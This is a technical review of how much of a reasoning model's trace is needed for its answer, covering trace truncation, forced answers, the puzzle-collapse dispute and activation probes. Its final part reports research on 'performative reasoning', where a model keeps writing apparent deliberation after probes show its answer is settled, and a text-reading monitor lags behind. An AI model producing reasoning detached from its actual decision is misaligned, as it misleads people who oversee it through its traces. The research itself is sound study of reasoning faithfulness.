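A better test is to remove the later solutions and see whether accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own correct responses over its longest ones. When the shortened versions ended at the first correct solution, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0% (ten of 500 problems), and mean length fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,016. When they also kept a second correct solution, accuracy was 92.8% and mean length was 1,331 tokens. On AIME 2024, that version solved one fewer of the 30 problems than the original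 model and used little more than half the tokens.

QwQ did not need most of its surplus text on MATH500, and one confirming solution seems to have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The experiment does not show that cutting the original model's responses at the same points would have preserved accuracy as well, since training may also have changed how the model wrote its first solutions.

### Attempts checked by a simulator

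Mathematics benchmarks usually provide only a final answer to check against, which reveals little about where a wrong attempt went wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, used puzzles whose solutions are lists of moves, which a simulator can play through to find the first illegal move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
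| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a target stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The team took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. They analysed the traces of only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They prompted it to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution. A script then found these lists, the simulator checked them, and the team recorded each one's position as a fraction of the trace.

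In Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, solutions early in the trace were often correct, and accuracy declined or fluctuated later. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose somewhat as the trace went on. With eight or more, it stayed near zero throughout. The other puzzles showed broadly similar changes as difficulty increased. On easy versions, Claude found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderate versions, it usually reached the correct solution late, and on hard versions it never did.

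Part of the decline in accuracy on small towers may come from how the Apple team handled repeats. If the same list of moves appeared more than once in a trace, they kept only its first appearance. Suppose a trace contains the correct list, then a wrong one, then the correct list twice more. Removing the repeats leaves the correct list followed by the wrong one, so accuracy appears to fall from 100% to zero. The rule doesn't change where the correct answer first appears, but it hides any later return to it. Chen and colleagues kept repeats, so "overthinking" in their results includes confirming an answer, while in the Apple analysis it mostly means exploring wrong alternatives.

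The study also counted reasoning tokens for five configurations of reasoning models, including R1 and two effort settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. Token counts rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most responses were well below the token limit. The fall was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as evidence of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale their effort.

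### The dispute over the puzzle results

Two published comments argued that the collapse came from the test rather than from a failure to reason. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that with enough disks, a full Tower of Hanoi solution is too long for the output limit. An early version estimated that this happens at around seven disks, assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Readers objected that they don't, and the revised estimate was 12 or 13 disks. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) also calculated a limit of about 13 and said that this matched the reported failures.

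Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well before the token limit. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 100 for a ten-disk tower that needs about 1,000. Lawsen accepts in a revised comment that the collapse happens well before the limit, and suggests instead that models choose to cut long lists short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

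The objection about River Crossing was right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that the puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs with a boat for four, but for at most five pairs with a boat for three and three pairs with a boat for two. The original experiments used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which is impossible, and marked the models wrong. The revised paper drops these cases and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Khan and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Without tools, o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle for five pairs with a boat for three, and in some runs it declared solvable puzzles impossible.

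Both comments also argued that the test measured typing out a solution rather than finding one. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they were mostly right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for a proper statistical test. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run Python code, and it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The Apple team replied that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself, and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

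Giving the models an algorithm had already failed to help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This is decent evidence for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm produces the moves directly. But for Checker Jumping, the supplied pseudocode was a backtracking search, so the model still had to find the solution by trial and error.

#### Cumulative error

The objection that best explains the collapse is cumulative error. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so even a constant error rate produces a sudden drop. With a 1% chance of error per move, the success rates would be:

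| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

At that error rate, the first mistake in a long enough puzzle comes at around move 100 on average, which is about where the Apple team found it for ten disks. The output limit therefore can't explain such early mistakes, but a small chance of error at each move still can. The team also ran R1 without random sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed at around the same puzzle size. This rules out unlucky sampling, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still make occasional mistakes.

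*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a later experiment consistent with this explanation. Models had to give only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

#### Which objections affect the trace analysis

Most of these objections concern the claim about accuracy. Output limits do not affect Claude's traces for one to seven disks, where a full solution takes at most 127 moves. The impossible River Crossing puzzles could only produce traces without a correct solution, but they do not affect the Tower of Hanoi patterns. The argument about tools concerns how to interpret the failures.

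Shortened lists are a more serious problem for the trace analysis, because the script could recognise a solution only if the model wrote out the moves. If a trace explained the recursive method correctly and then stopped, the script would find no correct solution in it. According to Lawsen, models working on large towers tend to skip the intermediate working and go straight to the final list. If so, reasoning tokens may fall at least partly because the model stops trying out complete lists in the trace. The model would still be spending its tokens differently, but not necessarily because of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

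Cumulative error can also delay the first-correct point in these puzzles. One slip in 255 moves makes a candidate answer wrong, so the first-correct point is where the model first writes a flawless list, which may be long after it worked out the method. On a 15-disk tower, a model may never reach a first-correct point if it must list the moves, but may reach one early if it can answer with a program.

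### Later models on the same puzzles

Newer models have solved larger puzzles, although accuracy still dropped sharply in tests from early 2026. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine kinds of puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the task. The paper treats an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching because it expects genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. But the formula it gives for cumulative error predicts an abrupt fall for any solver with a small, constant error rate.

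To study the mistakes themselves, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping and Tower of Hanoi, then asked for one move at a time. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. On Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors at most steps but failed more than half the time at a few. When they failed, they had usually chosen the right move but written down the resulting board incorrectly. At its hardest steps with 13 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of them. These look more like copying errors than planning failures.

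Pushkin and Abbé then built a system that prompts the model for the next move several times. When the answers disagree, the system has the model look eight moves ahead and takes a vote. With this system, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping in every run with 16 checkers a side, which takes 288 moves. In the Apple experiments, models had collapsed at four a side, or 24 moves. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 had the strategy in its prompt and the system used about 9 million tokens per solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a similar approach of single steps and voting solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

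So the sizes at which the 2025 models failed are not general limits on language models. GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than every model in these tests, but outsiders cannot repeat the trace analysis on them because their developers hide the raw reasoning.

### Counting steps instead of tokens

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, used a simpler measure, the ratio of the first correct step:

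ratio = number of the step where the correct answer first appears / total number of steps

They split each response at line breaks and calculated the ratio only for correct responses, so failed problems don't lower it as they do outcome efficiency. They tested R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter models from the previous section, and Qwen3-8B on MATH500. Every model continued well past the first correct answer in more than half of the samples. In one example, the model took 500 tokens to reach the answer and then wrote another 452. R1-Distill did no worse on this measure than DeepScaleR, which has had more training, or Qwen3-8B, which is more capable.

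*DyCon* (2026) used a similar ratio but had a language model judge where the correct answer first appeared. The median ratio was well below 0.5 for every model tested, but the ratio varied widely between problems.

Huang and colleagues also looked for shorter reasoning that the models could already produce. Their method extends several partial traces at once, keeps those the model gives the highest average probability, and stops when the reasoning in one of them ends. They then used these traces as two of the eight samples per problem in reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, mean length on MATH500 fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, and accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Models trained this way stopped sooner after reaching the correct answer. Together with the QwQ results, this is good evidence that models can learn to drop much of the surplus reasoning without losing accuracy, at least on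 mathematics of this difficulty.

Counting steps has its own drawback, since a step can be a single equation or a long paragraph. If a model solves a problem in a few long steps and then checks its answer in many short ones, the ratio will put the first correct answer too early.

### How the search can misplace the answer

The correct answer can appear in the text before the model has accepted it. In a multiple-choice question, a trace that considers each option in turn will mention the right one early, even if the model has no basis for choosing it. A small number such as 5 can also appear as an intermediate result. Both kinds of false match put the first-correct point too early and exaggerate the surplus. The risk is much lower for a list of 31 moves, which is very unlikely to appear by accident. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by looking only at complete solutions, but their results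 then depend on how well Llama separated the solutions.

A model may write out a full solution without settling on its answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models often move from an early correct answer to a wrong final one. This is harmful overthinking if the model had settled on the first answer, but if it was only testing that answer, it had not yet solved the problem. Studies limited to responses with a correct final answer miss these cases.

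Dividing by the length of the response also makes the position depend on what the model writes after reaching the answer. Suppose two models both reach the answer after 600 tokens, and one stops at 1,000 while the other continues to 3,000. Their first-correct points are at 60% and 20%, so the more verbose model appears to have found the answer sooner. The Apple study's normalised positions have this problem. They place the correct solution "early" in the trace for a small puzzle and "late" for a larger one, but readers can't tell from these positions how many tokens Claude used before or after the correct solution. Reporting F and T separately would avoid this.

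The search can also place the first-correct point too late if the model could have given the answer before writing it. Researchers can look for an unwritten answer in the network's activations, or they can interrupt the trace and ask the model to answer immediately. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) used interruption and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after a model's trial answer first matched its final one.

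## Forcing an answer from a partial trace

Cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once can reveal an answer that it has not yet written. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, credit this kind of test to Lanham and colleagues, who cut traces short in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The usual procedure has five steps:

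1. Let the model answer the question normally, and save its trace.
2. Cut the trace at chosen points. The text up to a cut is a prefix.
3. Give the model the question and one prefix, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning.
4. Add the opening words of a final answer, such as "The final answer is", and let the model complete them.
5. Score this forced answer, repeat for the other prefixes, and plot accuracy against position in the trace.

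The earliest prefix that yields the correct answer gives a first-correct point.

### Choices in the procedure

Researchers cut traces either after a fixed share of the tokens or at natural breaks in the text. Ballon and colleagues cut at every tenth of the trace, which makes traces of different lengths easy to average but can interrupt a calculation. *Thinking Past the Answer* cuts at every line break. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut at paragraph breaks and before words such as "wait" and "therefore". They merge fragments of fewer than 12 words with the previous step. In traces of more than 30 steps, they test about 30 evenly spaced prefixes.

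Forcing a single answer per prefix takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether a correct answer was lucky or reliable. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, sampled 128 answers after each line and recorded the share that were correct. On some questions this share levelled off within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. For multiple-choice questions, Ballon and colleagues use a shortcut, generating one token and reading off the probability that the model gives to each option's letter.

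The forced answer can be compared with the correct answer or with the model's own final answer. Comparing it with the correct answer shows when the model could first have solved the problem, but leaves out problems it never solves. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* compares it with the model's own final answer, which works for every trace. Its surplus of 41% to 52%, from the previous section, therefore includes tokens from failed attempts. If a model settles on a wrong answer early and never reconsiders, most of its trace counts as surplus, even though the model needed better reasoning rather than less.

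The share of a trace that looks removable also depends on whether the researcher looks for the first correct answer or the point from which the answer stays correct. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the forced answer is correct after steps 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The first success comes at step 2, so 80% of the steps look removable. But the answer stays correct only from step 7, so by that measure 30% look removable. Zhai and colleagues, *Thinking Past the Answer* and *Stop When Reasoning Converges* all use the first success or first match.

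### How much of a correct trace is removable

Zhai and colleagues gave four open-weight reasoning models 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH500, with three attempts at each. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended in a correct answer, and the results cover only these. For each trace they calculated

removable share = 1 − k/N

where N is the number of steps and k is the first step after which the forced answer was correct. They then repeated the test with an outside reader, GPT-4o mini, which received the same problems and prefixes and had to work out the answer from the prefix alone.

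| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, outside reader | MATH500, model itself | MATH500, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

When the models answered from prefixes of their own traces, they did not need 61% to 93% of the steps on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and test set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. QwQ's correct traces on MATH500 averaged 46 steps.

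The removable share was smaller on harder problems, but even at level 5, the hardest in MATH500, it was between 46% and 85%. The number of steps needed rose steeply. Between level 1 and level 5, the average k went from 1.6 to 19.0 for R1 and from 1.0 to 30.5 for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues write that total trace length grew faster still, but in that case the removable share would have risen, and it fell for all four models. The needed part of the trace seems to have grown faster than the rest, which suggests that much of the extra length on hard problems was useful. (Zhai and colleagues also offer a theorem that blames the surplus on training rewards that ignore length, which a later section examines.)

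The average removable share is 61%, but traces vary too much to safely cut that share from every one. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested fixed cuts on the same model and benchmark, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500. With the first three-quarters of each trace, the model kept over 90% of its correct answers. With half, it kept about three-quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Cutting every trace in half therefore removes less text than the 61% average, yet still loses about a quarter of the correct answers. For one problem, which involved converting a number between bases, R1 needed all 45 steps of its trace.

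The surplus also looks smaller on harder test sets. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested the same Qwen3 model on five sets, including AIME, olympiad problems and GPQA-Diamond, and found that just over half of the model's tokens came after the first match. Zhai and colleagues found that about 91% of the model's steps could be removed. Counting steps rather than tokens probably explains little of this gap, because Zhai and colleagues got similar results when they counted words. The harder problems and the inclusion of failed traces are more likely reasons.

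Ballon and colleagues found even less sign that the early part of a trace is enough to answer correctly. They tested five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. Accuracy generally rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace.

#### Traces missing from the sample

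Zhai and colleagues' figures leave out many of the traces that would have lowered them. R1 was correct in 77% of its attempts at the MATH500 problems, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 96.4% on the full set. One likely reason is that Zhai and colleagues limited traces to 8,192 tokens. Among the longest tenth of R1's outputs, 44% were correct, compared with 93% at the lengths where accuracy was highest. The level 5 results therefore cover only the problems that a model could finish and solve, which were probably the easier ones.

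Including the missing traces would probably have reduced the removable share, because each model tended to have a lower share on the MATH500 subjects, of which there are seven, where its traces were longer. The 8,192-token limit may not have worked in the same way for every model, since the longest tenth of Qwen3's outputs averaged 8,898 words, more than normally fit in that many tokens.

Testing only some of the prefixes in long traces has a smaller effect in the other direction. Zhai and colleagues estimate that it lowers the removable share by at most 3.3 percentage points. That limit holds only if the model keeps giving the correct answer once it has reached it. If the model answers correctly at an untested prefix and then switches to a wrong answer, the recorded first success can come much later than the true one.

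### What the model adds to the prefix

The gap between the model and the outside reader was largest for Qwen3, at 57 points on GSM8K and 60 on MATH500. In a comparison on 48 of its MATH500 traces, Qwen3 could answer from a shorter prefix than GPT-4o mini could in 96% of cases, and it needed 28 fewer steps on average.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style of trace, and that the size of the gap depends on how a model was trained. Training can't be the whole explanation, since R1-Distill's gap was 33 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH500. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 often solved the problem itself while producing the forced answer. GPT-4o mini was told to use only the prefix, and it may also be worse at solving these problems without writing out its reasoning.

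An example from the paper supports the same conclusion. R1 wrote 141 steps on a problem about seating people around a table. The first step only set up a counting method, but an answer forced right after it was correct. The model must have either done the remaining calculation outside the prefix or recalled the answer from memory.

#### The empty prefix

The experimenter has to include an empty prefix, with no reasoning in it, to separate what the prefix contributes from what the model can do alone. Zhai and colleagues' shortest prefix was one step long, so their results cannot show whether that step helped.

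*Thinking Past the Answer* includes the empty prefix, which makes a large difference. The study mostly tested models that reason about images. One of them, VL-Rethinker, scored 82.4% with no trace and 83.6% with a full one on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, so almost any trace on such questions will look like surplus. The text model Qwen3, by contrast, scored 25.0% on AIME 2025 without a trace and 58.3% with one.

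A model with an empty reasoning section may still reason in its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* includes a test of prompting models to skip their reasoning. On MATH500, Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 91.8% while using about half as many tokens as it did with normal reasoning. Llama-Nemotron-8B used more than twice its normal number of tokens, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 62.8%.

A forced answer therefore needs a strict length limit. Zhai and colleagues allow 64 tokens and have the model start inside the box for the final answer, which leaves room for only a short calculation. Ballon and colleagues allow a single token, which leaves no room for any calculation.

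The prefix must also reach the model as its own reasoning. If a service treats it as part of the user's message, the test measures how well the model uses reasoning presented as someone else's. Zhai and colleagues ran all four models through hosted services, and DeepSeek's current service ignores earlier reasoning that a user sends back in an ordinary conversation (see the first section).

#### The mismatched prefix

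Even if a prefix improves on the empty one, its content may not be the reason. The extra tokens give the network more text to process, and text that looks like reasoning might change how the model answers. Ballon and colleagues tested these explanations by replacing the prefix with other text of the same length:

| Text in the reasoning section | Change in accuracy from the empty prefix, in percentage points |
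|---|---|
| The model's trace for the question | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Length and style explain almost none of the gain. Shuffled tokens helped a little, perhaps because an answer that appears several times in a trace is still there after shuffling.

An empty prefix measures how well the model answers without a trace, and a prefix taken from a different question's trace tests whether any reasoning-like text would work as well. Both controls are needed because a mismatched trace can be worse than none. An experimenter who compares the real prefix only with a mismatched one would then count the harm done by the mismatched text as a benefit of the real one.

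The format of the answer can also distort the curve. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply between 90% of the trace and the full trace. Ballon and colleagues attributed the fall to formatting, though it looks like harmful overthinking. In 27% of its traces, the model put its answer in a box, as it would for a mathematics problem, and this pushed the single-letter answer towards "A".

### Stopping at the first correct prefix

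*Thinking Past the Answer* separates harmful overthinking, in which the model loses a correct answer, from verbose overthinking, which wastes only tokens. The study measured how accurate each model would be if it always stopped at the first correct prefix. These are the results for two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1, a model built for scientific work:

| Model and test set | No trace | Full trace | Stopped at first correct prefix | Harmful overthinking |
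|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

For the image models, the average gain was nearly ten points. The last two columns of the table show the same finding, because a question counts as solved under the ideal stop if any prefix gave the correct answer. The gain over the full trace therefore always equals the rate of harmful overthinking.

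Nobody could use this stop in practice, because finding the first correct prefix requires knowing the correct answer. The obvious alternative that doesn't require it is to stop once the forced answer stops changing. *Thinking Past the Answer* applied this rule to the image models, requiring five unchanged answers. The average trace shrank from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

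Such rules did much worse on text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* checked two of them against full traces from five models. At the first point where three forced answers in a row agreed, the answer was wrong 64% of the time, and in 55% of those cases the model went on to reach the correct answer in the full trace. At the first point where the model's confidence in its forced answer exceeded 0.95, the answer was wrong 44% of the time, and in 42% of those cases the model went on to reach the correct one. Zhai and colleagues tried an even simpler rule on R1, stopping when two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This cut the number of words by 68% but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often repeats intermediate results before it finishes a calculation.

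More careful rules maintain accuracy but save fewer tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes waiting until the model's steps start to repeat one another, and only then checking whether the forced answer is stable and confident. This saved 26% of tokens on average with no overall loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues insert the closing marker after each line and measure the entropy of the next token, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Stopping the reasoning once the entropy settled saved 12% to 22% of tokens on MATH500 and AIME 2025 without losing accuracy. Better rules may be possible, but these savings are a more realistic guide than the removable shares of 61% to 93% to how much someone could cut without knowing the answers.

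### First success and luck

Looking for the first correct answer gives the model many chances to be right by accident. If a model guesses independently and at random on a four-option question at each of ten prefixes, the last of which is the full trace, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The final guess is correct only 25% of the time. On 69% of questions, then, an earlier guess would be correct and the final one wrong. These questions would count as harmful overthinking, although the model never solved any of them.

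In practice, forced answers are far from independent, because each prefix shares most of its text with the one before. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 126 lines. That many independent guesses would almost always include the correct answer, yet on 22% of the questions no prefix produced it.

However, even a little independence between forced answers is enough to produce the reported harm. Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on 44.2% of the GPQA questions, and on half of those it had given a correct forced answer earlier. Two independent guesses among four options would include the correct one 44% of the time, and three would include it 58% of the time. Switching between options at random two or three times could therefore account for the whole GPQA result.

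#### Free-form questions

*Thinking Past the Answer* reports evidence against this objection. For the image models, the rate of harm was 0.24 on free-form questions and 0.11 on multiple-choice ones. If luck were responsible, harm should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to succeed.

These rates do not count all questions, though. They are shares of the questions on which at least one prefix gave the correct answer, and this changes what luck predicts. Lucky hits are rarer on free-form questions, but after one occurs, the final guess is also less likely to be correct. For ten independent guesses, the figures would be:

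| Chance that one guess is correct | Correct at least once | Correct at the end | Harm as a share of all questions | Harm as a share of questions correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 25% | 69% | 74% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 35% | 88% |

Pure guessing also produces more harm on free-form questions by the study's measure. The two groups contain different questions too, and the free-form ones may have been harder, so the comparison cannot rule out luck.

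The results for text models are better evidence against blind guessing, because those rates count all questions. Harm was 33% for both models on AIME 2025, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 20% to 22% on GPQA. Blind guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the AIME results. But the AIME traces had about three times as many lines, which gave the models more chances, and the competition has only 30 problems. A model may also have narrowed the answer to a few candidates, in which case a correct forced answer could be partly luck without being a blind guess.

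The study offers two other kinds of evidence, but neither settles the question. When it repeated the measurement on one image benchmark with different random seeds, prompts and answer-extraction models, the order of the questions by first-correct point stayed much the same. Questions that a model always answers immediately or never answers would keep their places anyway, so this agreement is weak evidence about lucky hits on the questions in between. The study also had another language model compare the last correct prefix with the final trace and label the mistake made between them. Most labels were logical or visual errors, and arithmetic was never the most common type. But the labeling model was told to choose the best available category even in ambiguous cases, so it would also label a lucky guess that the original model later dropped.

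#### Fewer chances and repeated runs

Comparing only two points in the trace can reduce the role of luck. Ballon and colleagues count a question as lost if the model answers it correctly with an empty prefix and wrongly with the full trace. They found losses of 7% to 11% on GPQA-Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro.

Guessing could still explain most of this loss. With full traces, the five models got between 27% and 51% of the GPQA-Diamond questions wrong. If their immediate answers to those questions had been blind guesses, a quarter would have been correct, which gives a loss of 7% to 13%. For MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same calculation gives 2% to 4%, slightly less than the observed loss.

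Another approach is to rerun the same questions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer before ending up wrong*, applied Ballon and colleagues' method to Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 questions from the same two test sets. On 14.9% of them, the model had the correct answer at some point and lost it. When the author reran those questions from the start, the model lost the correct answer again on 46.8%, a far higher rate than on questions it had originally answered correctly or never got right. In about a quarter of the reruns, the model lost a correct answer to which it had given a probability above 0.9.

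Losses that recur at such high confidence are harder to attribute to guessing, although a model can be confident without a good reason for its answer. The author accepts that guessing remains possible, because a hard question will tend to produce lucky guesses every time. A commenter proposed sampling many continuations from the prefix that gave the correct answer. The author replied that this has the same weakness, since a model that had guessed correctly would also tend to lose the answer when it continued.

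Requiring the answer to stay correct excludes correct answers that the model soon abandons, but it also delays the first-correct point whenever the model briefly considers a wrong alternative, even if it had good grounds for its earlier answer. Sampling many answers at each prefix, as Wang and colleagues do, is more informative because it shows whether the model gives the correct answer reliably or only as one of several.

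### Steps that are unnecessary for the answer

Even a reliable forced answer shows only that the model can give that answer without the rest of its trace. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as showing that the later steps were useless. Suppose a model would answer correctly 60% of the time after step 5 and 99% of the time after step 12. A single forced answer after step 5 will probably be correct, and if it is, steps 6 to 12 will count as removable even though they make the answer much more reliable.

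Checking has a similar problem, since a check that confirms a correct answer looks unnecessary only in hindsight. The sample also includes traces in which a check corrected a mistake, but the removable part of those traces begins after the correction. The count of removable tokens therefore includes checks that changed nothing, without showing how often other checks fixed a mistake.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps and tested whether the forced answer changed. On MATH500 it changed in only 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%), although for R1 alone it changed in 8.3%. They take this as further evidence that more than 90% of steps are dispensable, but the later steps remain in place and often repeat the deleted step's result. If the model calculates that 12 × 15 is 180 in one step and adds 20 to 180 in the next, it can do without the first step because the second contains the 180.

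The end of the trace usually also reveals the answer. When Zhai and colleagues showed a judge only the last 5% of each QwQ trace, it found the correct answer every time. Deleting an early step from such a trace could hardly change the outcome, even if that step was important when the model wrote it. To test whether a step contributed, an experimenter has to change it before the model writes the rest of the trace.

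## Reading the coming answer from activations

Forcing an answer interrupts the model, and the interruption may push it towards an answer it had not reached. A probe avoids this problem because the model writes its trace as usual. It is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations.

Researchers build a probe by running the model on many questions, saving the activations at every token, and labeling each trace with the model's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. They train the probe to predict this label from the activations of a prefix of the trace. Then they test it on new questions and plot its accuracy against position in the trace.

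In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at a single token. Averaged over all positions, it predicted R1's final answers on MMLU 31.9% of the time, barely above chance. They also trained an attention probe, which learns which tokens in a prefix matter and gives them more weight when averaging the activations. It predicted the answers with 88.0% accuracy.

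The likely reason is that R1 does not carry its coming answer in readable form at every token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports similar evidence from two conventional models. It copied activations from single reasoning tokens into a run where the model had to answer directly. On average, only 17% of these activations recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

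A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. To check for this, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This control is weak because random labels contain nothing for any probe to learn. Forced answers provide better support for the probe results, since they need no training and gave similar results.

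### Comparing the probe with a reader of the text

At each paragraph break, Boppana and colleagues compared predictions of the final answer from the probe, a single-token forced answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the trace so far. They told Gemini, the monitor, not to solve the question and to return "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing what looks like deliberation even though its answer can already be read from its activations. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond,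 all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, a pattern Boppana and colleagues call genuine reasoning.

To put a number on the difference, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measured its slope at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences:

performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

| Model and test set | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
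|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, a rate of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose by about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. A rate near zero means that the two rose by about the same amount, but one may still be more accurate than the other. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would have a rate of zero.

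The difference between the two test sets is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, because Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and transferred them unchanged. Poor transfer could make the probes miss an early answer, but it can't explain the low rate for R1, because the forced answers gave nearly the same rate.

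The monitor's instructions may account for part of the gap on MMLU. The probe always had to pick an option, but the monitor's prompt favoured "N/A" over an early guess. A monitor that had to guess might have done better at the start.

### Difficulty, recall and unsettled answers

Boppana and colleagues conclude that easier tasks produce more performative reasoning. However, they also note that MMLU questions mainly require recall, which a model may manage in a single pass, while GPQA-Diamond questions often take several steps. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of recall would require obscure factual questions and easy multi-step ones, neither of which the comparison isolates.

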